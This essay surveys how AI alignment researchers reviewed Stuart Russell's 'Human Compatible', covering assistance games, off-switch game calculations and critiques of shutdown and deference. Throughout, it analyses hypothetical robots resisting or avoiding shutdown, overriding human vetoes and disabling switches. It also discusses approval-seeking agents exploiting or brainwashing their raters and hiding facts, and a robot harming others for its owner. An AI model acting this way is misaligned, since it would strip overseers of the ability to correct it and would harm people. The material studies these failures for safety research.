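# How the AI alignment community reviewed Stuart Russell's "Human Compatible", 2019 to 2020

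## Russell's proposal and the places where it was reviewed

Stuart Russell is a professor of computer science at the University of California, Berkeley, where he leads a research group called the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI). He and Peter Norvig wrote *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, a textbook used at more than 1,300 universities. Viking published his book *Human Compatible: Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* on 8 October 2019. The book is written for a general audience, but Russell also hopes to persuade AI specialists to rethink their basic assumptions.

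Some of the closest readings of the book came from the AI alignment community, a loose group of researchers and bloggers who study how to make AI systems do what people actually want. They publish much of their work on web forums and blogs. Many already knew the papers behind the book, and they wrote their reviews for readers who knew a fair amount about Russell's proposal.

### The standard model and its replacement

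Russell says AI researchers call a machine intelligent to the extent that they can expect its actions to achieve its objectives, which people supply. He calls this the standard model. *If We Succeed* (Russell, 2022) is a later essay that restates the case and describes the same pattern in AI and well beyond it. Reinforcement learning systems maximise a reward function (a rule that scores outcomes), control theorists minimise a cost function, statisticians minimise an expected loss, and economists maximise utility or welfare.

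In an episode of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Alignment Podcast* (2019) released the same day as the book, Russell said he broke with this model in about 2013. He said that the model is tolerable while machines are weak, because anyone who supplies a wrong objective can reset the machine and try again, but that if the machine is more intelligent than people, a wrong objective sets up a kind of chess match that people would lose.

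It is easy to specify the wrong objective. King Midas asked for everything he touched to turn to gold, and his food and daughter turned to gold too. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), which Russell co-wrote, cites this legend along with an example from his textbook, in which a vacuum robot is rewarded for cleaning up dirt. The robot's best policy is to dump the dirt out and clean it up again, indefinitely.

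The owner can't rely on the off switch either. As Russell puts it, you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead. A robot whose only objective is to fetch coffee needs no survival instinct to resist shutdown. If someone switches it off, there will be no coffee, so a plan that begins by disabling the switch scores better than one that leaves it alone. The same is true of almost any other fixed objective.

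Russell doesn't expect people to stop building AI, because the prize is too large. He estimates that raising everyone on Earth to the living standard of an American at the 88th percentile would lift world GDP from $76 trillion to $750 trillion a year. At a 5 per cent discount rate, the extra income has a present value of $13.5 quadrillion. That leaves changing the kind of AI that people build, and for this he offers three principles:

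1. The machine has a single objective, which is to realise human preferences as fully as it can.
2. It starts out not knowing what those preferences are.
3. Its ultimate evidence about them is what humans do.

The principles are meant to guide designers, not to be written into code, and Russell defines their terms broadly. "Preferences" covers everything a person might care about, however far into the future. "Behaviour" includes commands, refusals to answer, and every book or film ever made. A request for coffee is evidence about a much larger set of preferences. The person would rather have coffee than not, but doesn't want the robot to kill anyone, empty a bank account or walk 300 miles across a desert to get it. The robot has a reason to ask first when its plan might violate a preference it doesn't know about.

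The second principle changes a machine's behavior only if the machine can learn more about its objective while it runs. A machine that can never learn more may as well average over the possible objectives and pursue the average, in which case it behaves exactly like a standard-model machine with a fixed goal. Russell explains that this shortcut fails once the machine can gather more evidence, because watching, asking and waiting then have a value of their own. His proposal therefore depends on the machine continuing to get information from people during use.

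According to Rohin Shah (2019), in issue 69 of the *Alignment Newsletter*, an email digest of alignment research, Russell is optimistic that people will switch from the standard model to his proposal, because the standard model is bad at learning what people want and there is a lot of money in learning it. Shah's own example is an assistant that knows its owner's preferences about meeting times well enough to schedule meetings unaided.

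### Assistance games

The assistance game is the mathematical version of the three principles. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced it under the name cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, or CIRL. Plain inverse reinforcement learning infers a person's reward function from watching them act. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues saw two flaws in having a robot learn a reward function this way and adopt it as its own. The first is that the robot would come to want things for itself. A robot that sees its owner reach for coffee every morning should learn to bring coffee, not to want it. The second flaw, which is harder to fix, is that the method assumes the person performs the task efficiently, as if alone. A person with a robot watching might slow down, explain the steps and point out where the spare coffee is.

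An assistance game has two players, a human and a robot. Their shared reward at each step is $R(s, a^H, a^R; \theta)$, where $s$ is the state of the world, $a^H$ and $a^R$ are the human's and the robot's actions, and $\theta$ represents the human's preferences. At the start, $\theta$ is drawn from a probability distribution that both players know, but only the human sees its value. Both players then act at every step and observe each other's actions. The best pair of strategies has the highest expected total reward, with later rewards counting somewhat less.

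Shah matches the parts to the principles: the robot's only payoff is the human's reward, only the human knows what that reward is, and the robot has to learn it from the human's actions. The robot assigns a probability to each possible $\theta$ and raises the probability of those that would make the observed action likely. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that the robot can play optimally using only these probabilities and the current state of the world.

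The human has a reason to teach because the robot's mistakes reduce the reward they share. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues illustrate this with office supplies. A person makes two items, in any mix of paperclips and staples, and the robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth $\theta$ to the person and a staple $1-\theta$. Suppose $\theta$ is 0.51, a slight preference for paperclips. Someone ignoring the robot would make two paperclips, worth 1.02. If the robot starts with every $\theta$ between 0 and 1 equally likely, and assumes the person is an expert working alone, it learns only that $\theta$ is above one half. Its average estimate becomes 0.75, so it makes 90 paperclips, which are worth 45.9 to the person. If the person had instead made one of each, worth 1.00, the robot would have inferred indifference and made 50 of each, worth 50. The total would then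 be 51 instead of 46.92, even though the person's own two items would be worth 0.02 less.

Larger games take a lot of computation to solve, because the original method needed a set of actions that grows exponentially with the number of possible reward parameters. In *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018) removed an exponential factor by using the fact that the human has full information. This let them solve bigger games, in which the human did teach and the robot got more reward by interpreting the human's actions as teaching.

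### The off-switch game with a rational human

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) reduces the assistance game to one decision. The robot is considering an action worth $U$ to the human. It can take the action without consulting the human; switch itself off, which is worth 0; or announce the action and wait for the human to either allow it, for $U$, or switch the robot off, for 0. The human knows $U$, while the robot has only probabilities for its possible values. A perfectly rational human allows the action whenever $U$ is zero or more and switches the robot off otherwise.

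Say the robot gives probability 0.6 to the action being worth +10 and 0.4 to its being worth −20. Its three options come out as follows:

- Act: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−20) = −2
- Shut down: 0
- Wait: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = +6

So the machine waits, because the human will allow the action if it's good and veto it if it's bad, making the result zero instead of a loss of 20.

In general, waiting is worth the average of $\max(U, 0)$, which is never less than the better of acting and shutting down. It is strictly more whenever the robot thinks that $U$ could be positive and could be negative. This holds even when the robot is confident. If the probability of the good outcome rises to 0.99, acting is worth 9.7 and waiting is worth 9.9. The advantage disappears only when the robot is certain, and even then acting is no better than waiting.

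The robot waits because the human's choice carries information. If a coin toss controlled the switch instead, then with the original numbers waiting would be worth half of −2, or −1, which is worse than shutting down. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues contrast their result with earlier work by Soares and colleagues, who had tried to adjust a robot's utility function so that it would accept shutdown. That approach could at best make the robot indifferent between disabling the switch and switching itself off, whereas the uncertain robot in the off-switch game has a positive reason to leave the switch working. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) contains a new proof of the result for a rational human, in a model where the robot estimates the human's utilities from a signal the human sends.

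The theorem assumes that the human never makes a wrong decision, and a safe outcome also requires that the robot's beliefs don't rule out the truth. Much of the community's technical argument with Russell is about these two conditions.

### Forums, a newsletter and three blogs

LessWrong is a public discussion site for people interested in reasoning well. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, founded it in 2009. By 2019 AI was one of its main subjects, but members also posted about unrelated topics such as food safety. Most members of the Alignment Forum, a more specialized sister site that opened in 2018, did technical alignment research. Their posts also appeared on LessWrong, where anyone could join the discussion.

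The Alignment Newsletter was a weekly email of research summaries, which Shah edited and also posted to the forums. Shah put its readership at about a thousand. Shah wrote all of issue 69, a bonus issue on Russell's book and the most relevant papers. As in other issues, each entry had a summary of the work's claims, given without comment, and usually a separate passage headed "Rohin's opinion". The statement that social media algorithms push users towards more extreme politics, for example, is in the summary, so it reports Russell's view and not necessarily Shah's.

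Neither half covers the book evenly. Shah wrote for people who already knew AI safety, and therefore reorganised the material and skipped arguments meant for newcomers. In the opinion, Shah first agreed with much of the book and then said the rest would concentrate on disagreements, so the amount of criticism is a poor guide to Shah's overall verdict. Shah sketched a fuller account of the disagreement with Russell only in the comments, because it had seemed too unclear to send to a thousand people. Shah also explained there that a hostile review of the book was left out because the review's argument was too hard to follow.

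Alex Turner (2019) posted the first review, *Thoughts on "Human-Compatible"*, on 10 October 2019, one day after opening the book. Shah's newsletter reached the forums on 19 October, and Shah copied it the same day to the EA Forum, the discussion site of the effective altruism movement. Peter McCluskey (2020) posted the next review, also titled *Human Compatible*, on a personal blog on 17 January 2020 and on LessWrong two days later. Scott Alexander (2020) followed with *Book Review* on the widely read blog Slate Star Codex on 30 January.

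The last review was by the economist Robin Hanson, on the blog Overcoming Bias. Hanson (2020), in *Russell's Human Compatible*, gives no exact date, but explains that the book reached him late, with a note dated March 31, because his university had only just restarted its mail for a new semester. He also says the book was published "last Oct.", which puts the review in about August or September 2020.

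These reviewers read one another's work. Shah linked to Turner, and McCluskey recommended Turner's review as written by someone who, unlike McCluskey, did real AI safety research. Alexander sent technically minded readers to Yudkowsky and the newsletter. In the book, Russell also quotes Alexander's summary of the AI risk debate with approval, and the index lists Slate Star Codex.

### The reviewers' ties to CHAI

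The two earliest reviewers both had ties to Russell's centre, CHAI. Shah was a graduate student there and mentioned, in the review's opinion section, "other graduate students at CHAI" who worked on problems that the book passes over. Turner had worked there for the previous two summers and said so in the review's first paragraph, and later added that this had not led to close knowledge of how Russell thinks. McCluskey, Alexander and Hanson mention no connection to the centre.

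CHAI also asked for reviews. In October 2019, a staff member helping with the launch posted on the EA Forum, encouraging people to order the book early and review it on Amazon and Goodreads. The staff member asked for genuine reviews and said that even unfavourable ones would help, since a large number of reviews improves a book's search ranking. A reader replied suggesting that Shah's newsletter piece, already out by then, should go on Amazon too. The request was aimed at people likely to be sympathetic, which matters more for interpreting the star ratings than the long reviews.

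The comments under Turner's review give a clearer sign of how the ties might affect what people said. One commenter wondered why Russell hadn't set out the agenda in more technical detail, when even graduate students at CHAI apparently knew little about it. Someone answered that Russell had been busy with academics, policymakers and the book. In another reply, someone warned that quoting an organisation's people in ways that reflect badly on it makes those people less likely to speak, and added that they would now be more inclined to keep quiet themselves when asked about CHAI. So people at the centre may well have had doubts that they never posted, although Turner and Shah each published serious objections within two weeks of the book's publication.

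## What the reviewers accepted and doubted

Shah accepted the book's central proposal, to build machines that pursue our objectives rather than their own. He also enjoyed reading one person's integrated view of AI progress, risk, technical solutions and governance, which he said he rarely gets to do. He disagreed with an earlier step in the argument, Russell's picture of how people will build powerful AI.

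### Breakthroughs or learning alone

Russell thinks the bottleneck to powerful AI is algorithms, and writes in *Human Compatible* that focusing on raw computing power "misses the point entirely". Shah's summary lists the conceptual breakthroughs Russell thinks are still needed: understanding language and common sense, accumulating knowledge the way human cultures do, discovering how to organise actions into hierarchies, and deciding what to think about next. Shah could imagine powerful AI arriving by learning alone, with a good enough training process producing these abilities without anyone working out how to specify them. He took this to be the implicit belief behind the research at OpenAI and DeepMind.

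The difference matters for safety because of inner alignment, the problem of whether a trained system pursues the objective it was trained on. Training rewards behaviour, but designers can't choose the reasons behind it. A robot that learns to get out of mazes in which the exit door is always green may have learned to look for exits or for green things, and its training score is the same either way. Shah suspected that this problem wouldn't arise for the kind of AI Russell has in mind. He also thought the book gives the impression that, with one human and one robot, designers only need to get the objective right. He expected other problems too, and mentioned work on robustness (behaving well in unfamiliar or hostile conditions) and transparency (seeing what a system is doing inside).

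A third doubt concerned the link between behaviour and preferences. Russell's machine needs a model of how people's preferences lead to their actions, and Shah thought this "extremely hard to get completely right". People are nearly always in the middle of a larger plan, and most alternatives never occur to them. Shah's example was writing the newsletter. He hadn't weighed it against becoming a fireman, so a machine watching him type would learn very little about which he'd prefer.

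In *Human Compatible*, Russell assumes that an adult who watched two sufficiently detailed films of possible future lives could say which one they preferred. This is a weaker claim than that people are rational. To avoid catastrophe, he needs to assume only that people can recognise a catastrophic future when someone spells it out. But nobody can show people these films, so the machine still has to infer their preferences from ordinary behaviour. Shah allowed that its model of how people behave might not have to be perfect, since a machine that is uncertain about people's preferences would let them shut it down and correct mistakes as they came up, but he wasn't convinced that this would be enough.

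In the comments under the newsletter, Shah described a kind of AI for which the book's plan would make sense. He said he had made this model up after reading the book and that Russell hadn't proposed it. The AI is roughly Bayesian, with explicit plans and explicit beliefs that it updates on evidence. Its planning and causal reasoning run on algorithms that people can inspect. Deep learning supplies only low-level input, as vision does for the human mind, so people have no more reason to worry about it taking over than about their own vision doing so. The breakthroughs that made this AI possible also make it cheap to run, so a sudden jump in capability is more likely.

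A machine whose intelligence sits entirely in explicit algorithms has no inner alignment problem. The main remaining danger is misspecification, where the machine's assumptions exclude or distort the truth. Shah's remedy was something equivalent to the Solomonoff prior, which gives some probability to every hypothesis that a computer program can express, and more to simpler ones. Nobody could run that in full, so the machine would keep a small set of hypotheses and expand it whenever they failed to explain the data. A commenter in the same thread didn't trust universal priors to solve the problem. Two models of a person can predict the same observations but assign that person different values, so even a lot of data might leave the machine with the wrong values.

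If Shah is right about learning, the book has little to offer on machines built that way. Another commenter complained that Russell spends only one paragraph on black boxes. In it, Russell says people are lucky not to have to tame a highly intelligent machine that someone has already built, because then "we would be toast". He compares such a machine to something from outer space, and rejects whole-brain emulation and the simulated evolution of programs because they guarantee that nobody will understand the result.

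Russell hopes someone will one day prove a safety theorem for a machine with known components, connected in a known way, whose learning algorithms optimise rewards that the designers have defined. He admits that researchers are a long way from proving it for really intelligent machines. It's hard to see how anyone would specify the components, connections and rewards for one enormous trained network.

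### Turner and the approval-directed alternative

Turner thought the book was a key tool for outreach, though he couldn't see how Russell's research agenda fits together. He remembered a professional responding to AI risk with a lazy personal attack, so he was glad to see one of the field's most distinguished researchers publicly rebut the common objections. He also praised Russell for teaching readers to find the flaws in a fixed objective for themselves.

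For simplicity, Turner considered one irrational human and one robot. The robot has to learn the person's preferences, their beliefs and the kinds of mistakes they make, all at once. He also raised fully updated deference, the worry that a machine stops deferring once it has learned all it can. Turner thought it would be silly to answer a research agenda with a list of unsolved problems, since research exists to solve them. He objected that the plan seems to need many components to be right enough, and he saw little protection if one of them isn't.

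His main example was the problem of identifying the human. A machine's model of the world will keep improving, because better predictions help it get more reward. But its designers have to specify which part of the model represents the person before the model exists, and the finished model may not divide up the world the way people do. If the designers hold part of the model fixed so that their specification keeps working, the machine may later have a reason to change that part to predict better. A slightly wrong specification could be disastrous, because the machine would then infer and serve the "preferences" of something that isn't a person.

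Turner preferred approval-directed agents, an idea from the alignment researcher Paul Christiano. In *Approval directed agents*, on the website Arbital, Christiano describes a human, Hugh, and a machine, Arthur. Arthur estimates how highly Hugh would rate each possible action if he considered it at length, then takes the action with the highest estimate. Hugh's imaginary deliberation can include powerful computers, many assistants and hindsight, so Arthur can end up much smarter than Hugh. Turner liked the idea because of what happens when the estimates are off. In *Act based agents*, also on Arbital, Christiano argues that a machine needs only the vaguest understanding of humans to guess that its user wouldn't approve of a plan to kill them.

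A commenter objected that approval-directed agents have the same problem as Russell's machine, because the agent, Arthur, must still learn what "considered at length" means and must start from some model of the real Hugh, its overseer. Turner replied that Arthur doesn't have to locate Hugh in the world, only imitate his ratings, which ordinary machine learning can do from examples. If Arthur imitated them poorly, it would perform worse but not necessarily cause a disaster. Turner thought that selecting a machine to maximise a signal reliably produces dangerous subgoals, such as resisting shutdown, and that they are otherwise very unlikely. Another commenter warned that if users would disapprove when the machine learns an unwelcome fact, it has an incentive to hide the fact or act as if it didn't know.

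Turner's reply has not held up well, and he later abandoned it. By 2022 he was arguing that a smart approval-directed agent with many actions to choose from would find ones that exploit errors in its model of the human to get a high rating. Picking the highest-rated action is still a search for a maximum, even if the agent looks only one step ahead. He expected this problem to be fairly mild when the set of possible actions was small.

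Steven Byrnes (2026), in *“Act-based approval-directed agents”, for IDA skeptics*, still thinks the idea may have some merit. A machine whose goal is a good final rating has a reason to brainwash the person who gives it. But if the machine judges its plans by what that person would think of them now, a brainwashing plan scores badly before the machine acts on it. Byrnes compares this to someone who takes pride in being honest because a person they admire values honesty. Even the idea of tricking that person into approving would feel wrong to them.

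Byrnes says he doesn't know how to solve two remaining problems. No human can check billions of plans, so the machine needs a learned substitute for the human, and the substitute may judge plans differently than the real person would. The substitute also can't judge a plan for a technology that the real person wouldn't understand.

### McCluskey's 5 or 10 per cent

McCluskey guessed that Russell's rules had only about a 5 or 10 per cent chance of turning out to be a good answer to the dangers of AI. He didn't say how he reached that number, and it sounds more dismissive than the rest of his review. He thought Russell argued fairly convincingly that machines designed to follow these rules would be relatively safe, which he considered much better than most authors manage. He wanted the rules to get a fair amount of research, but he doubted whether they were easy enough to implement to compete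 with less safe designs.

Researchers can give a machine an objective by showing it many correct examples or by specifying a reward that is easy to measure. It was unclear to McCluskey how they would encode "human" or "preference inferred from behaviour" in a machine that hasn't already learned a great deal, or how the machine would start learning without an objective. Designers could write in some first guesses about what people want, but the machine might mistake a guess for the goal. For example, it might predict that King Midas will be happier if everything he touches turns to gold. If that prediction becomes its objective, it will resist finding out that he regrets his wish. McCluskey wondered whether designers could begin with an easier objective and switch to Russell's once the machine understood the concepts, and how they would know when to switch.

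Developers of language models have since followed roughly that order. They first train a network to predict text, which gives it a working grasp of words like "human" and "preference", and then train it on people's judgements of its answers. So the chicken-and-egg part of McCluskey's doubt looks much less serious than it did in 2020. The Midas part still applies, because those judgements are a measurable proxy for what people want, and a machine can pursue that proxy instead.

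As an alternative to Russell's approach, McCluskey pointed to the researcher Eric Drexler's proposal to give each system only narrow, short-term goals. McCluskey expected that if this was a good route to human-level AI, developers would take it before anyone implemented Russell's approach. In 2026, companies sell something somewhere in between, a general model that customers use for one bounded task at a time.

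McCluskey also asked whether the standard model is standard, since few people seemed to be defending it. Russell calls the neglect of uncertain objectives a huge blind spot, but McCluskey thought most researchers had been right to postpone the question, because uncertainty would make current systems more complex without a clear benefit. A commenter on LessWrong answered that nobody had deliberately decided to adopt the standard model, but that nearly all the algorithms the field produces, in search and logic as well as deep learning, assume that somebody has specified the goal. The one exception the commenter knew of was human-robot interaction, where researchers have struggled with objectives that are hard to write down.

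Russell (2023) gives much the same reason in written testimony to the US Senate, saying he borrowed the phrase from physics because the approach is so pervasive. "Standard" here describes what researchers do, so it doesn't matter much that few of them would argue for it.

### Hanson on asking for too much too early

Hanson was the least persuaded of the four. He pointed out that Russell sometimes seems to want only a few bright people to look into the problem, but elsewhere asks AI and its neighbouring fields to abandon their current methods. Hanson reads this as ruling out even a satnav that minimises travel time and requiring every automated decision to draw on one vast, continually updated representation of all human preferences. This overstates Russell's demand, since in passages Hanson quotes, Russell says the standard model worked well for machines with a limited scope of action and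 becomes untenable as their scope grows.

Hanson's stronger point was about timing. Russell put superintelligence about eighty years away and expected some time to prepare, because it needs several major breakthroughs. Hanson replied that so far ahead nobody knows even the rough outlines of the systems, which might turn out to be many small services of the kind Drexler describes. He added that engineers have almost always waited for fairly concrete designs before working out how to prevent particular failures. Russell had asked whether anyone would call it too soon to worry about an asteroid due to hit Earth in 2069. Hanson thought a better comparison was warning people in 1500 about nuclear weapons, since they could have done little except build up general resources and wait.

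Hanson was right that the designs were still unclear, as Shah's dispute with Russell shows. But waiting is a good policy only if there is plenty of time. In July 2023, less than three years after Hanson's review, Russell told a Senate subcommittee that many researchers felt artificial general intelligence was on the horizon and might exceed human abilities in every relevant dimension, according to the executive summary in the Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Stuart Russell Testifies on AI Regulation at U.S. Senate Hearing* (2023).

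Hanson also had a personal reason to dislike the paragraph on black boxes. He had written a book about "ems", human minds copied from brains and run on computers, which Russell dismisses as obviously a bad idea. Hanson said that any argument against ems based on control also applies to humans, whose objectives are just as opaque. A commenter replied that the threats that control humans don't carry over to ems. If one copy of an em commits a crime, it isn't clear whether to punish that copy or all of them, or how humans could punish either.

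### When everyone has a robot

Shah and Hanson agree most closely on what happens when there are many people. Russell's example is Harriet, who owns a robot called Robbie. If Robbie cares only about Harriet, and she doesn't care about anyone else, he may steal for her, delay someone else's plane, or make Ivan even later than she is for their meeting. Russell thinks legal liability would just teach Robbie to avoid detection, and that Robbie would find endless legal ways to benefit Harriet at others' expense. But if Robbie cares about everyone equally, he will leave for Somalia, where people need him more, and nobody will buy such a robot. Russell tentatively suggests giving Robbie some loyalty to Harriet, perhaps in proportion to what she paid, and having society compensate her when it wants his help.

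Hanson objected that any extra weight on Harriet could still lead Robbie to steal for her. In the comments he added that a negative weight on harming others amounts to a large positive weight on helping them, which would again produce the robot nobody buys. A commenter disagreed, arguing that a machine can take the status quo as its baseline and treat making someone worse off differently from failing to make them better off. People often draw this distinction, so it's hard to see why a capable machine couldn't.

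Hanson and Shah both thought Russell had imagined a world in which only Harriet has an advanced robot. Hanson said that if nearly everyone has one, the other robots will watch for violations and coordinate to discourage them, and smart robot servants will cause no more cheating than smart human servants do. About ten months earlier, Shah had argued that people already penalise each other socially for breaking norms, and that this "may scale up naturally" once everyone has a superintelligent AI. He added that the result depends on whether AI does more to help people break norms or to help them detect and punish violations.

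Shah's more cautious version is better. Russell is often worried about cases where Robbie makes sure nobody notices, and more robots on watch help only if they are better at spotting such tricks than Robbie is at hiding them. How evenly people share the technology also matters. McCluskey had complained that Russell says little about how much stronger the most powerful AI will be than a typical new one. If the gap is large, the owner of the strongest robot has little to fear from everyone else's.

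### How powerful AI got built

Seven years after the book came out, Shah looks mostly right about learning. The leading systems of 2025 and 2026 are large neural networks, trained on huge amounts of text and then on tasks with feedback. Developers did not write explicit modules for common sense or hierarchical planning. The systems use language fluently, and reinforcement learning has taught them to reason at length, check their steps and change course, which covers a good part of what Russell called managing mental activity. A commenter under Byrnes's post cited GPT-5.4 Pro, an OpenAI model that solved an open problem from FrontierMath, a set of very hard math problems.

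Russell's list isn't finished. A deployed model's network generally doesn't change as it works, so it forgets what it learned on one job unless something saves notes for the next. Byrnes argues that a machine can't pick up this kind of continual learning by imitation, and he expects a different, more brain-like design to be able to reach superintelligence. If he is right, some of the breakthroughs may still lie ahead. The training methods behind today's reasoning models could also count as conceptual breakthroughs, which would make Russell's forecast look better. That wouldn't help his safety plan much, because the plan fits best with algorithms that people can read, and these methods produce unreadable networks.

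Penguin reissued *Human Compatible* in Britain on 28 September 2023, according to the Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Human Compatible has been Reissued in the UK in 2023* (2023). The new edition has an afterword of about 26 pages on developments since 2019, when large language models became prominent. In a statement published by Senator Chuck Schumer's office, Russell describes training as quintillions or more of small random adjustments to a network's parameters. He calls the trained systems black boxes and says their internal principles remain a mystery.

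Developers have ended up with something close to the task that Russell said would leave us toast. In *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies*, Nate Soares (2023) expected this to continue, because the fastest way to build more powerful systems will probably keep revealing little about how they work. Turner later added a note to his review, warning that it treats reward functions as specifying goals, which he now considers a misconception. He now thinks that rewards shape the network during training, and that the goals it ends up with are a separate question.

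In a later exchange, Shah said that nearly all his other disagreements with Russell follow from the question of whether machine learning leads to general AI. He said that if he shared Russell's expectations and had to pick an existing research agenda, he would pick assistance games. The critic he was talking to disagreed, replying that the main objections to assistance games hold however people build AI.

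## The dispute over assistance games and inverse reward design

The off-switch result assumes a human who never errs and a robot whose beliefs don't rule out the truth. Real people and programs won't always meet these conditions, and the technical dispute is about how much of the result still holds when they don't.

### A human who makes mistakes

In the original example, the robot's action is worth either +10 or −20. If the human makes the wrong call 10 per cent of the time and the robot puts the probability of +10 at 0.6, the robot still waits, because acting is still worth −2 on average and waiting is worth 4.6. The value of waiting is 0.6 × 0.9 × 10 from good actions the human allows, minus 0.4 × 0.1 × 20 from bad actions the human fails to stop. With a perfect human, it would be 6.

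At a probability of 0.99, the robot instead acts without asking, as it would at any probability above about 0.95. Acting is worth 9.7 and waiting only 8.89, because mistaken vetoes now lose 0.99 on average while correct ones save only 0.18. Acting is also better for the human on average if the robot's confidence is justified, but if the action is really worth −20, the human loses 20 without a chance to use the switch.

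The robot might go ahead even after a veto. Suppose it announces its plan, the human orders it to stop, and it is able to ignore the order. A veto is nine times as likely for a bad action as for a good one, so the robot's confidence that the action is good falls from 0.99 to about 0.92, and going ahead is still worth 7.5. The *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) mentions a debate over whether this sort of disobedience is desirable. Smitha Milli and colleagues had proved in *Should Robots be Obedient?* (2017) that a robot with correct beliefs loses nothing on average by departing from a person's orders. Designers could make the robot less sure of itself, but Shah noted that a very uncertain robot is much less able to help.

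*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024), by Garber, Subramani and colleagues, including Russell, shows that a robot playing optimally sometimes avoids shutdown even when the human is perfectly rational. This can happen when the human doesn't see everything the robot sees, because the robot expects the human to veto actions they would allow if they knew more. Letting the two communicate doesn't reliably fix this, and limited communication can even make the robot defer less. This looks like a more serious gap in the original theorem than human error, since a capable machine will often know things that its overseer doesn't.

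### Carey's faulty robots

The other condition was that the robot's beliefs don't rule out the truth. Carey (2017) dropped this condition in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* by putting a bug in the robot's reward function.

In Carey's game, the human recommends an action at each step and the robot decides whether to follow the advice. A safe path gives a reward of 1. A risky path gives either 2 or −50, with equal probability, depending on the human's preferences. One robot in ten has a sign error in its code, so it expects to gain 54 where the human would lose 50. It does not account for the possibility that it is faulty. It therefore rates the risky path above the safe one whatever the human's preferences are, and ignores advice to take the safe path. In 5 per cent of games, a faulty robot meets a human who stands to lose 50, and these games contribute −2.5 to the average reward per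 game. Nothing the human does can make up for that, since no game gives a reward above 2.

Adding a shutdown option doesn't help, because the faulty robot expects to do better by carrying on. Carey then hard-coded the robot to obey shutdown orders. The human can now recommend the safe path and order a shutdown if the robot goes the other way, a strategy worth 0.9 on average. But if the faulty robot can find a route where the human has no chance to give the order, it takes that route and the average turns negative again.

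Carey also tried changing the robot's rewards. If the robot gets a large reward for shutting down, even robots that work properly shut down, and the human gets nothing. A subtler change is to make the reward for shutting down equal to what the robot would have expected from continuing. This works if avoiding the switch slightly reduces the robot's reward, but fails if avoiding it increases the reward even slightly, for example because the robot can reuse the switch's parts.

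Carey chose the 10 per cent and the sign error as illustrations, so the game isn't evidence of how often such failures would occur. Sign errors do happen, though. In 2019, OpenAI researchers training GPT-2, an early language model, on human ratings accidentally reversed the sign of the reward in a code change. The model learned to write the kind of text that raters were told to score lowest. The researchers were asleep and noticed only when training had finished.

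Carey's best argument, which doesn't depend on the numbers, is that people need a shutdown button when everything else has gone wrong, so the button shouldn't rely on everything else being right. He wanted a small, simple module, ideally one that engineers could verify, that could override the rest of the system. The system should have no incentive to remove the module and some small incentive to keep it. He thought it quite feasible to describe such a system as an assistance game, so he was less hostile to Russell's programme than his paper's title suggests.

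Researchers still disagree about what to require. Carey, following Soares and colleagues, wanted a robot to have no incentive to press its own shutdown button. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) drops a similar requirement, on the grounds that a machine may be right to encourage shutdown when its actions would lead to catastrophe. It also ties the required behaviour to particular circumstances. On that approach, whether disobedience is a feature or a bug could depend on the setting.

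### Fully updated deference

Yudkowsky's objection applies even to a robot without bugs. The robot can learn what people know about its objective by watching them. Once it has learned all it can, it averages over the remaining possibilities and has the same reasons to stop people from switching it off as a machine with a fixed objective. A clever robot would foresee this, so it has a reason to resist shutdown from the start if it expects to do better by staying on and learning than people would do after switching it off.

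Scott Alexander, who reviewed the book on Slate Star Codex, returned to the objection in 2022 on his later blog, Astral Codex Ten. *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* describes a machine that sincerely tries to optimise human preferences and concludes that it should fill the universe with paperclips in people's favourite colour. The machine is not quite sure which colour that is, when it should be unsure whether people want paperclips at all.

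Shah made the related complaint that the off-switch game ends too soon. It is over once the human has chosen and the robot has either acted or shut down. In reality, a robot that stays on can keep learning. If it's fairly confident that doing nothing is harmless, it could disable the switch, do nothing, and watch the human until it works out why they wanted to turn it off. With the error-prone human above and a probability of 0.6, deferring is worth 4.6. A robot that could learn the true value of its action by watching would expect 6, because a mistaken veto could never stop it.

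Shah didn't find this very alarming. He thought a robot that sits idle until it understands how to be useful is "hardly a catastrophic outcome", and that the really bad outcomes come only when a robot grows confident in the wrong reward. He replied similarly to Carey and Yudkowsky, saying he thought their objections were a problem only if the robot's beliefs about the reward are wrong. If the beliefs are right, by the time the robot has nothing left to learn, it knows that people don't like being killed and do like being happy, and it should act accordingly. Turner, who had raised Yudkowsky's objection in his review, was more worried, but he allowed that all might be fine if the robot could extract the person's true preferences.

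A later theorem supports Shah. *Human Control* (2023), which Carey co-wrote, gives four conditions that are together enough to make an assistance-game robot shut down whenever a vigilant human would ask it to:

- The robot has worked out the hidden facts, such as the human's preferences, that bear on the decision.
- Its decision to shut down actually takes effect.
- The human doesn't request shutdown when there is no need for it.
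- The robot knows what the human has observed.

A robot that meets the first condition is about as fully updated as it can be, and it still shuts down when it should. But the third condition excludes a human who wrongly vetoes one good action in ten.

Shah's reply is correct, but it concedes a lot. Uncertainty was supposed to protect people from mistakes in the objective, but it can't protect them from mistakes in the prior (the probabilities the robot starts with) or in the rule the robot uses to learn from behaviour. Someone still has to specify both well enough for the robot to learn the right objective. Shah noted that a wrong model of how preferences lead to behaviour would cause the same trouble as a wrong prior.

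### Russell's answer on priors

Russell answers in *Human Compatible* that the machine should never give any hypothesis zero probability. It would add hypotheses whenever its existing ones explained the evidence badly, like the machine Shah imagined after reading the book.

In Carey's own game, a small doubt about its reward would have been enough to make the faulty robot shut down. His robots assume that the human errs less than 1 per cent of the time. If the faulty robot had given a probability of just 1 per cent to its reward having the wrong sign, an order to take the safe path, followed by an order to shut down, would have raised that probability to at least 98 per cent.

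In a 2020 interview with the 80,000 Hours podcast, Russell also suggested that machines could get a sensible prior about people in general from books, since novels show characters making choices and sometimes explain their motives. The machine would then refine that prior for each person. For example, it might learn that someone is a vegan who voted for Donald Trump, and have to reconcile the two.

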